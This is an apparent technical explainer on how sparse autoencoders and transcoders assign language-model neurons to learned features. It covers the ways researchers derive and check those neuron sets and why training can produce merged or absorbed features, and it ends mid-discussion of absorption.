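# How a sparse autoencoder assigns neurons to learned features, and how to check the assignment

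## Neurons, features and what a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes the list of numbers that a layer of the larger network produces for an input and rewrites it as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, treat these patterns as candidates for the concepts a network uses, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or legal terms. When the autoencoder works directly on a layer's neurons, each pattern has one weight per neuron, and the heavily weighted neurons seem to be the ones that represent the concept.

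Sometimes the neurons do carry the feature. But training can also produce a pattern that matches nothing in the model, or a single pattern for several unrelated things, and the weights over the neurons look just as definite in those cases.

### Neurons

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and for every token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its results. Attention heads move information between tokens, while MLP blocks (short for multi-layer perceptron) transform the vector at each token separately. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of the field, an MLP block adds

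$$\Delta h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

to the residual stream. Here $h$ is the current residual-stream vector, $W_1$ is a matrix that maps it into a hidden layer, usually a much wider one, and $W_2$ maps the result back. The vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

A neuron is one entry of that hidden layer. It takes a weighted sum of $h$, passes the sum through $\sigma$ and outputs a single number called its activation. The matching column of $W_2$ is the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream per unit of activation. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 239,616 neurons, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

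One reason to start from neurons is that $\sigma$ acts on each hidden entry separately, which gives the neuron axes a special role in the computation. Barez and colleagues call such a coordinate system a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such axes, because one could rotate it and adjust the surrounding weight matrices to match without changing the computation.

Often, though, no single description fits a neuron. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found one that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older example is a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

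This need not mean that the information is lost. Suppose, as an invented example, that Korean text produces the activations (1.6, 1.2, 0) in three neurons, while an HTTP request produces (0, 1.2, 1.6). The middle neuron outputs 1.2 both times, so its activation alone does not distinguish the two inputs, but the pattern across all three neurons does.

### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. "Feature" here means an underlying feature, a property that the model represents or uses, whether or not anyone has found it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours represented in two dimensions. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, so at least some of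 the colours must overlap. A readout of one colour then picks up traces of another, an effect called interference.

Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning each is absent on most inputs. For example, a network can fit two features into a single dimension by storing the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. As long as they rarely occur together, a ReLU on the stored number recovers the first, and a ReLU on its negative recovers the second. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that in this two-feature case, as the features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers nearly all the variation in both, whereas every linear readout leaves at least half of it unexplained.

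*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small ReLU networks learn such arrangements in training, with feature directions that form regular shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedrons. The paper also described it as very unclear which of its findings carry over to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still list superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise without it. For example, if a model's feature directions are perpendicular but do not line up with the neuron axes, every neuron responds to several features even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

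Bricken and colleagues use a small calculation to show how neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. Their example is a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on feature A, the model predicts the next token perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. They also trained models in which neurons typically fire one at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

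Neurons are a better unit of analysis than this suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and that about a hundred neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours. So a small set of neurons can be meaningful without an autoencoder, which gives researchers something to compare an autoencoder's assignment with.

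### The autoencoder

If features are sparse combinations of neurons, recovering them is a case of sparse dictionary learning, a problem that vision scientists and signal engineers had worked on since the 1990s. In 2022, Lee Sharkey and colleagues suggested that a very simple network might solve it for language models, in Conjecture's interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations from known directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions, and trained an autoencoder on them. To their slight surprise, it recovered the directions when the sparsity penalty was in the right range. When the penalty was too weak, the autoencoder reconstructed the data well but missed the directions. The diagnostic plots for the MLP activations of a small six-layer language model differed so much from those for the artificial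 data that the team drew no firm conclusion.

Two papers then established the method on language models in autumn 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual stream of two small Pythia models. Bricken and colleagues worked on the 512 neurons of their one-layer transformer.

In the form that Bricken and colleagues use, with one formula per learned feature, the autoencoder first computes

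$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x - b_d) + b_i\big)$$

and then rebuilds its input as

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

The vector $x$ holds the activations on one token and has $n$ entries. There are $m$ learned features, usually many more than $n$. The vector $w_i$ holds the encoder weights of learned feature $i$, which determine how strongly it responds to $x$, and the offset $b_i$ sets how strong that response must be to activate the feature. The feature's activation is $f_i(x)$. When active, the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ along its decoder direction $d_i$, a unit vector with $n$ entries. The constant vector $b_d$ is subtracted by the encoder and added back by the decoder. An autoencoder's learned features form its dictionary. Many papers call a learned feature a "latent".

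Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise, on average over a large sample of activation vectors,

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x).$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the input and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with feature activation and is weighted by $\lambda$. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more learned features than entries in $x$ could copy its input in infinitely many ways that don't separate it into distinct features. Each decoder direction $d_i$ must have length one because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to compensate, without making the activations sparser.

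Researchers would like to penalise L0, the average number of features active on one input. But a count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't minimise it directly, and they penalise the sum of the feature activations instead. This makes the activations too small. A commenter on the Conjecture report worked out the simplest case, in which a single feature has to reproduce the number 2 and the loss is the squared error plus the size of the feature's output. The loss is lowest when the output is 1.5. Autoencoders trained with this penalty therefore tend to underestimate how strongly features are present.

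The three-neuron example shows why a learned feature needs both encoder weights and a decoder direction. The ideal decoder directions are the Korean and HTTP patterns scaled to length one, which are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). But an encoder that used the Korean pattern as its weights would also respond to HTTP requests, because both patterns include the second neuron. Encoder weights of roughly (0.92, 0.44, −0.33) give a full-strength response to Korean text and no response to HTTP requests. The third neuron has a negative encoder weight, even though it isn't in the Korean pattern, because its activity is evidence of an HTTP request. Bricken and colleagues saw the same effect in trained autoencoders, where features with similar decoder directions had encoder weights that pointed further apart. Cunningham and colleagues instead forced the two sets of weights to be equal, which halves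 the memory needed and avoids having to choose which set to interpret, though they noticed somewhat worse results on MLP data.

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 learned features. They did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096 features.

Later variants mostly change the rule that decides which features are active:

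- The original ReLU autoencoder keeps every positive value and relies on the penalty for sparsity.
- TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, $k$ per input on average, so that a complicated input can use more features than a simple one.
- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and passes on only the values above it.

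Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) catalogue more than a dozen designs in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. Barez and colleagues find that no design is best for every purpose, and caution that better reconstruction at equal sparsity does not reliably lead to better results in practice.

### Where the autoencoder sits

The vector $x$ in the formulas need not contain neuron activations. Researchers attach autoencoders at three places in or around an MLP block, and the meaning of the decoder weights depends on the place.

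Bricken and colleagues applied their sparse autoencoder to the hidden layer's activations, just after the ReLU. Each entry of $x$ is therefore one neuron's activation, and each decoder direction has 512 entries, one per neuron. If the seventeenth entry is large, the learned feature contributes strongly to the reconstructed activation of neuron 17 when it is active.

An autoencoder on the MLP block's output receives the activations only after $W_2$ has mixed them. Its decoder weights refer to coordinates of the residual stream, so relating them to neurons requires working back through $W_2$. An autoencoder on the residual stream is even further removed from the neurons, because that vector also contains everything that the attention heads and earlier layers have added. The residual stream of Pythia-70M, one of the models that Cunningham and colleagues used, also has 512 entries, which are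 easy to mistake for neurons, but none of them is one. Many of the autoencoders now in common use are trained on the residual stream, including the publicly released ones for Gemma-2-2B in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*.

### What "these neurons encode X" asserts

Suppose a researcher trains an autoencoder on neuron activations, inspects one learned feature and concludes that certain neurons encode Arabic script. That conclusion contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

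An assignment is a claim that certain neurons go with a learned feature. Those neurons, with their signed weights, are the feature's neuron set. The set depends on whether the weights come from the encoder or the decoder, and on how large a weight must be, in absolute value, to count.

It also includes the claim that the learned feature matches its concept label, "Arabic script". Bricken and colleagues split this claim into specificity (when the feature is active, Arabic script is usually present) and sensitivity (when Arabic script is present, the feature is usually active). A feature can have high specificity but low sensitivity, or the reverse.

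It is also a claim that the model uses the feature. The training loss has no term for what the model does with $x$ afterwards, so, as Bricken and colleagues point out, an autoencoder could in principle learn structure in the training text that has no bearing on the network's function. Shi and colleagues similarly note that a network need not use a feature that can be described well in words. Even so, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* observes that researchers commonly interpret learned features as features the model uses. Sharkey, in a later review of the Conjecture report, doubted that this holds in general. He thought that autoencoders probably do not find the most functionally relevant features, and that the ones they find are too fine-grained.

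This report discusses two kinds of error in learned features. A spurious feature helps reconstruction but corresponds to nothing the model represents or uses. A mixed feature joins two or more distinct underlying features, as when one unit responds to "bank" meaning both a lender and a riverside.

It can be hard to tell whether a particular feature is spurious. In some of their dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of learned features that fire on about one token in ten million and almost never make sense to a human reader. They thought the cluster was an artefact of autoencoder training. Neel Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model and found that more than half of his features belonged to a similar cluster, and that nearly all of these shared the same encoder weights. The direction of those weights was the same when he trained with different random starting weights,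 which suggested to him that it reflected something about the model, although he could not say what it meant.

Barez and colleagues judged that by 2026 sparse autoencoders had become a standard tool with systematic failure modes. They advise treating a dictionary as one workable approximate decomposition of the activations, since other dictionaries may reconstruct the same activations equally well from different features.

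## Reading the neuron set off a trained autoencoder

A trained autoencoder contains no list of the neurons that belong to each learned feature. Researchers have to derive one, and they have four main ways of doing so:

1. Take the neurons with the largest decoder weights.
2. Take the neurons with the largest encoder weights.
3. Record the learned feature and the neurons on many inputs, and take the neurons whose activations correlate best with the feature's.
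4. If the autoencoder sits on the MLP output or the residual stream, compare the decoder direction with the vector that each neuron writes.

Each procedure measures something different, so they can return different neurons for the same feature.

### Decoder weights

Sorting neurons by the absolute value of $d_{ij}$, the entry for neuron $j$ in the decoder direction of feature $i$, shows which activations the feature contributes most to reconstructing. A negative weight lowers an estimate that the constant $b_d$ or other active features would otherwise make too high. It does not mean that the feature drives the neuron below zero, since neurons in a ReLU layer never output negative values.

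Trained decoder weights are rarely exactly zero, so someone has to decide where the neuron set stops. Take an invented layer of six neurons and a feature with the decoder direction

$$(0.7,\; 0.5,\; 0.4,\; -0.3,\; 0.1,\; 0).$$

The squared weights are 0.49, 0.25, 0.16, 0.09, 0.01 and 0, which add up to one. If a neuron counts whenever its weight is at least 0.1 in absolute value, the set has five members. If the rule is to keep the largest weights until they cover 90% of the squared weight, the first three neurons are enough. The participation ratio needs no threshold:

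$$\frac{1}{\sum_j d_{ij}^4} = \frac{1}{0.3364} \approx 2.97.$$

It equals $k$ when $k$ neurons share the weight equally, so here it suggests an effective size of about three, though it does not show which three neurons to count. The choice of rule matters most for neuron 4, which has a sizeable negative weight. The 0.1 cutoff includes it, but the 90% rule leaves it out.

How strict a fixed cutoff is also depends on the layer's width. If a unit-length direction spread its weight evenly over 512 neurons, each weight would be about 0.044, so 0.1 is roughly twice an even share. Over 10,240 neurons, the width of an MLP layer in Google's Gemma 3 4B, an even share is about 0.01, so 0.1 is about ten times an even share.

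Differences in scale between neurons cause a further problem. Suppose the first five neurons in the example have the following usual ranges, measured as the standard deviation of their activations:

| Neuron | Decoder weight | Usual range | Weight divided by range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.0 |

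The ranking is now reversed. When the feature's activation is 1, it contributes an amount equal to about a third of neuron 1's usual range but twice neuron 5's usual range.

The raw ranking depends partly on arbitrary units. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a neuron's input weights and offset by ten and divide its output weights by ten without changing the model's output. The neuron's activations become ten times larger, and because the autoencoder's reconstruction loss measures errors in raw units, errors on that neuron count far more in training. Dividing each decoder weight by the neuron's usual range removes the dependence on units, but it also raises the rank of neurons that hardly vary. To account for a neuron's effect on the rest of the model, one can instead multiply each decoder weight by the length of the neuron's output vector. This also cancels the units, and it raises the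 rank of neurons with small activations but large output weights.

### Encoder weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) describe the encoder as reading from the model and the decoder as writing to it. They argue that a feature is its encoder and decoder vectors together, rather than the decoder direction alone.

In the earlier example with Korean text and HTTP requests, a neuron set based on the encoder would include the third neuron, which has an encoder weight of −0.33 for the Korean feature but no decoder weight. Including this neuron is correct for predicting when the feature will fire, but misleading for identifying which neurons are active on Korean text.

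Neuron $j$ contributes its encoder weight times its activation to the feature's response, so a large encoder weight on a neuron that barely varies has little effect. To compare neurons by their encoder weights, one should therefore multiply each weight by the neuron's usual range, rather than divide by it as with the decoder weights in the table.

The choice between encoder and decoder matters more the further apart the two vectors point. Liu and Deng report that the two are closely aligned in the autoencoders for Gemma 2. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model, are weak evidence that the two diverge there. They compared each feature's encoder weights with the vectors through which tokens enter the model, and its decoder direction with the vectors the model uses to predict tokens. In early layers, many features matched a coherent group of tokens on the encoder side and almost none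 did on the decoder side. In late layers the pattern reversed, and more than half of the features in the final layer matched on the decoder side. But Llama uses different vectors for incoming and predicted tokens, so even a feature with identical encoder and decoder vectors could give different results in the two comparisons.

### Correlation over many inputs

Correlation leaves the autoencoder's weights aside. One runs the model on a large sample of text, records the learned feature's activation $f_i$ and each neuron's activation $x_j$ on every token, and computes

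$$r_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(f_i, x_j)}{\mathrm{sd}(f_i)\,\mathrm{sd}(x_j)}.$$

Dividing by both standard deviations (sd) removes any difference in scale. The procedure also works wherever the autoencoder is placed, because it uses only the two records of activations.

A neuron can belong to a feature's set even if its correlation with the feature is low. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of tokens, and a neuron is active on all of those plus another 9% of tokens. If both are either on or off, their correlation is only 0.30, even though the neuron is active every time the feature is. Correlation therefore tends to understate the role of polysemantic neurons, which serve several features and so are active on many other inputs.

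Selecting neurons by their correlation with a feature can also include neurons that don't belong to it. For example, one learned feature might respond to "Monday" and another to calendar dates, and a certain neuron might belong only to the dates feature. Mondays and dates often appear together, so the neuron correlates with the Monday feature. Its decoder weight for Monday can still be near zero, because the dates feature already accounts for its activity. The decoder weight differs from the correlation in the same way that a regression coefficient does.

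Bricken and colleagues used both decoder weights and correlation to examine the Arabic script feature in their one-layer transformer. In the feature's decoder direction, 27 of the 512 neurons have weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value, and the three largest in magnitude are all negative. A random direction in 512 dimensions would have only about a dozen weights that large, but the feature's large weights are still not confined to a small group of neurons.

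The researchers considered whether the many weights might cancel out, making the feature a sharpened version of one neuron. They looked for the neuron whose activation correlated best with the feature's over about 40 million examples. That neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. They also could not find the feature by browsing neurons. When they searched every neuron's 20 strongest examples for Arabic script, they found only one neuron with any, and its examples were 18 in English, one in Arabic and one in Cyrillic. They thought the mixture of languages made sense as superposition, since a text is rarely in two languages at once and one neuron can respond to several with little interference.

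Bricken and colleagues found correlation more reliable than decoder weights for finding a single neuron similar to a feature. In earlier experiments, correlation had occasionally found such a neuron when the decoder weights had not, perhaps because the neurons' activations differed in scale. This is weaker evidence for using correlation to choose a whole set of neurons, where companions such as the dates neuron would be a bigger problem.

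### Output weights

For an autoencoder on the MLP block's output or the residual stream, one can compare each decoder direction with the neurons' output vectors, the columns of $W_2$. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It ignores length, which helps because some autoencoders don't fix the length of their decoder directions.

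In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The residual stream has fewer entries than the MLP layer, so training took less compute. They also expected using it to help with features that the model spreads over several layers, which an autoencoder trained on a single layer's neurons could capture only in part.

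A high cosine similarity shows that a neuron writes in the feature's direction, but not that the neuron is active when the feature is. The decoder direction also does not determine a unique set of neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, each MLP layer has 10,240 neurons but the residual stream has only 2,560 entries, so infinitely many combinations of neurons add up to the same vector. If the autoencoder was trained on the residual stream, the feature may not come from any neurons in that layer, because attention heads and earlier layers also write to the stream.

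High similarities are at least unlikely to arise by chance. If all the directions in Gemma 3 4B were random, the best match among the 10,240 neurons would typically have a similarity of only about 0.08.

### Features that match one neuron

The Arabic feature has no counterpart among the neurons, but many learned features do. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for such features in 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. A feature's encoder weights therefore correspond to a neuron's input weights, and its decoder direction corresponds to the neuron's output weights.

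These models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual-stream vector $h$ and multiplies them:

$$a_j = \sigma(g_j \cdot h)\,(u_j \cdot h).$$

Here $g_j$ and $u_j$ are the neuron's two sets of input weights and $\sigma$ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The activation $a_j$ can be positive or negative. When its magnitude is large, $\sigma(g_j \cdot h)$ is usually close to $g_j \cdot h$, so the neuron roughly multiplies $g_j \cdot h$ by $u_j \cdot h$. If these two values are similar in size, the direction that matters most is $u_j + g_j$ for positive activations and $u_j - g_j$ for negative ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one per sign, and advise others to do the same. In a neuron set, "neuron 17, strongly positive" and "neuron 17, strongly negative" may represent unrelated things.

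They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the same neuron. They chose the threshold from plots in which these features form a separate cluster, although the gap between that cluster and the other features lies anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the transcoder.

Requiring both matches is important. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled neuron-feature pairs whose decoder similarity was at least 0.8 and measured how well the neuron's activation predicted whether the feature would fire, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The median score was 0.22 for pairs with encoder similarity below 0.5 and 0.96 for pairs with encoder similarity between 0.7 and 0.85. Comparing output weights alone would have assigned all of these features to their neurons, even though many of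 the neurons were poor predictors of when their features were active.

Neuron features are a small part of most dictionaries but fire often, on average more than ten times as often as other features. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, with the 0.6 threshold, they make up 5.9% of the dictionary and 57.9% of all feature activations. In Gemma 3 27B the figures are 37.1% and 82.8%. The stricter threshold of 0.7, averaged over each half of a model's layers, gives lower and more varied results:

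| Model | Neuron features in the dictionary, second half | Share of active features, first half | Share of active features, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |

How common neuron features are in early layers varies by model. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of activations climbs from near zero in the first layers to more than half by the middle. Across the 13 transcoders, their average share in the first half of the layers ranges from 10% to 46%, and in Qwen 3 1.7B it is higher in the first half than in the second. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe neuron features as rare in early layers, which is too strong as a general rule. They suggest that early-layer neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful as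 targets for a transcoder.

All these figures are for transcoders. The one direct test on sparse autoencoders used the MLP output at a single layer of Gemma 3 4B. With a looser threshold of 0.5, 4.4% of learned features matched a neuron, and those features accounted for 19% of activations. The pattern is the same but weaker, and it may not hold for autoencoders trained on neuron activations or the residual stream.

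A feature and a neuron are not interchangeable, even when they match well. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature fires about a third as often as its neuron, so a concept label that fits the feature may be too narrow for the neuron.

Features without a matching neuron are harder to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined eight features in Gemma 3 4B that respond to a token's position in a line of text. Seven of them tracked a single neuron. For the eighth, 462 neurons showed a similar pattern across line positions, with correlations above 0.7, but none had matching weights. Selecting neurons by correlation would have assigned hundreds to this feature, while comparing weights would have assigned none. The feature's response was a broad bump across line positions, a shape that many unrelated neurons can resemble.

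The results are more encouraging for a prompt that asks for the translation of the Russian word for "red". Gemma 3 4B activates three polysemantic neurons at layer 22, where it has no dedicated neuron for red. Transcoder features at that layer combine two to four neurons, and some of these features respond only to red. The superposition hypothesis predicts neuron sets like these, but this is a single case study, which the researchers call preliminary.

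Encoder weights are also harder to trust when a feature matches no neuron. In transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained with the TopK rule, the encoder weights of such features stayed close to their random starting values, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. Interpreting those weights would therefore partly mean interpreting random numbers. The problem depends on the training setup, since in a transcoder with the JumpReLU rule, most features that ever fired had moved well away from where they started.

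### Building neuron groups directly

The difficulty of choosing a cutoff disappears if each feature has only a few nonzero weights to begin with. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, achieve this with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, an older technique that needs no encoder. They collect neuron activations in a matrix $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and look for two smaller matrices whose product approximates it:

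$$A \approx ZY.$$

Each column of $Z$ is one feature, given as signed weights over the neurons. The matching row of $Y$ gives how strongly that feature is present on each token. The entries of $Y$ cannot be negative, and zero means the feature is absent. Earlier work on images found that such constraints tend to make a method build each input by adding recognisable parts.

The algorithm alternates between computing the best $Z$ for a fixed $Y$, using a least-squares formula, and updating $Y$ while $Z$ is fixed. To update $Y$, it multiplies each entry by a nonnegative factor, which improves the fit without producing negative numbers. At each step it keeps only the 1% of weights in each column of $Z$ with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. For GPT-2 Small, which has fewer neurons per layer, it keeps 5%.

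The neuron set is then the list of nonzero weights. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 9,216 neurons per layer, each feature gets 92 neurons. The method's settings fix this number, so it doesn't measure how many neurons the model uses for a concept. The results also don't clearly favor one setting. When Shafran and colleagues kept 5% or 10% of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B instead of 1%, scores for how well features detected their concepts fell in some layers and rose in others, and most of the changes were small compared with the variation between features.

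The sets for related features also overlap. Shafran and colleagues counted the neurons shared by the features for the seven days of the week. All seven shared a core of neurons, the weekdays shared further neurons with one another, as did Saturday and Sunday, and each day had some of its own. Randomly chosen features shared few neurons with any of them. A neuron in the "Monday" set may therefore represent days in general, and only part of the set should be labelled "Monday". The researchers merged the features step by step into broader ones, from single days to parts of the week to days in general, by applying the factorisation again to $Z$.

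Factorisation is most attractive when there are only a few concepts of interest and someone can supply examples of them. For their main tests, Shafran and colleagues used 200 sentences that a language model had written about 20 concepts, and extracted between 100 and 400 features. More than three-quarters of the features responded more strongly to new sentences about their concept than to neutral ones, a result comparable to that of large public autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. Autoencoders with 100 features, trained on the same small dataset, did worse. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because autoencoders normally train on billions of activation vectors and the researchers found the small ones unstable. With weak sparsity settings, features were active too often, and with strong settings, many never fired. The comparison still shows that factorisation can work with very little data.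 It is not yet known whether it works with thousands of features, and there is no reason to expect a feature for a concept that is missing from the example sentences.

### Using neurons without learned features

Sometimes the learned feature is an unnecessary intermediate step. To find which neurons produce a particular behaviour, one can measure their influence on that behaviour directly. Arora and colleagues do this to find circuits, which are small parts of a model that account for how it performs a task.

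Their main test is subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should do the opposite. The researchers measure this preference as the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. For each neuron, they multiply the change in its activation between the two sentences by the slope of the score difference with respect to that activation. They compute the slopes for all neurons in one backward pass through a version of the model in which linear approximations replace the nonlinear steps. They then average the products over 300 sentence pairs and keep the neurons with the highest averages.

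To check the selection on new sentences, they replaced the activation of every unselected neuron with its average and measured how much of the difference between the verbs remained. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of it, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two.

Earlier researchers had found neurons a poor basis for circuits, and Arora and colleagues trace this to two choices. Previous comparisons used the MLP block's outputs, whose coordinates have no special role in the computation, and they relied on less accurate estimates of influence. Circuits built from neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than those built from MLP outputs, and better estimates of influence closed most of the remaining gap to autoencoder features. Using neurons also avoids two practical problems with autoencoders. An autoencoder never reconstructs activations perfectly,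 so a circuit of learned features has to include an unexplained error term, and following a model through training requires repeatedly adapting the autoencoder.

The method needs a measurable behaviour, and it finds neurons that matter for that behaviour without attaching a concept to them. A neuron in the agreement circuit may do something quite different in other sentences. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that this is mostly a problem at moderate activations. They tested whether a language model could tell units apart by the texts that activate them. It did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when it saw only the strongest examples, but noticeably worse with neurons when the examples came from the full range of activations.

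Learned features have their clearest advantage over single neurons on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "public health", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each phrase, they chose the neuron and the transcoder feature that best separated it from texts containing only one of its words. The text that activated the choice most strongly contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons. A simple classifier using eight neurons could still recognise the phrases almost perfectly, so the information was present in the layer but spread over a group of neurons.

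Even this advantage depends on which transcoder is used. On Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a transcoder trained so that smaller portions of its dictionary work on their own, and 2.6% for a plain TopK transcoder, although the two distinguished the phrases about equally well.

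## Why training does not guarantee the right assignment

Every way of deriving a neuron set starts from a trained dictionary, so a mistake in a learned feature carries over to its neurons. The training loss does little to prevent such mistakes, because it rewards accurate reconstruction with little feature activation, whether or not the learned features correspond to anything in the model. In several common situations, mixed features give a lower loss than correct ones, so training moves towards the mixed ones.

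### Merging two features

Suppose a model represents two underlying features along perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$, each of length one, and both are active at strength 1. The activation vector is $x = u + v$. A dictionary with decoder directions $u$ and $v$ reconstructs it perfectly with two activations of 1, so the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$. A single learned feature can also reconstruct it perfectly, if its decoder direction points halfway between the two:

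$$u + v = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The fraction on the right has length one, as the autoencoder requires, and the feature's activation is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The reconstruction error is zero whether the features are separate or merged, but merging them lowers the penalty by about $0.59\lambda$.

The effect on the total loss depends on how often the two features occur separately. If they always occur together, the activations contain no evidence that they are two features. If $u$ also occurs alone, the merged feature can reconstruct only half of $u$'s squared length. A dictionary with spare features can avoid that error by keeping separate features for $u$ and $v$ and adding the merged one for inputs that contain both.

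Demian Till argued in a 2024 post, *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, that the sparsity penalty may lead autoencoders to learn common combinations of features instead of the individual ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) illustrates the problem with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might learn the six basic features, while a larger one might learn all nine combinations, such as "blue square". The larger dictionary then uses one active feature per input instead of two, even if colour and shape are independent.

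One way to look for such combinations is to train a second autoencoder, which the paper calls a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. Bart Bussmann and colleagues had earlier used this technique to split a learned feature for Einstein into parts including "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

### Absorption

Training especially favors merging two features when one implies the other. For example, a word that is "short" always starts with S. Let $g$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $s$ the direction for "short", again perpendicular and of length one. Most words that start with S then produce $g$, while "short" produces $g + s$, so $s$ never occurs alone.

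With one learned feature for each direction, "short" adds 2 to the penalty. It adds only 1.41 if the specific feature's decoder direction is $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$ and the general feature is inactive on "short". Other S words still add 1 each, and the reconstruction is perfect in both cases. The second arrangement needs no extra learned features because $s$ never has to be reconstructed by itself.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this error and proved that it lowers the loss. Their proof doesn't require decoder directions to have length one, so the penalty falls all the way from 2 to 1. The conclusion also holds with unit-length directions. If the specific feature takes over a share $\delta$ of the general direction, the penalty on "short" is

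$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which decreases steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. Gradient descent can therefore reach full absorption in small steps, each of which lowers the loss.

Absorption distorts the neuron sets of both features. In an invented example with four neurons, "starts with S" has the pattern (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and "short" has the pattern (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). After absorption, the decoder direction of the "short" feature is about (0.57, 0.42, 0.42, 0.57), so its neuron set includes neurons 1 and 2, which belong to S words in general. The encoder weights of the "starts with S" feature become (0.8, 0.6, −0.6, −0.8). The negative weights keep the feature silent on "short", but it would be wrong to conclude from them that neurons 3 and 4 are evidence against an initial S.

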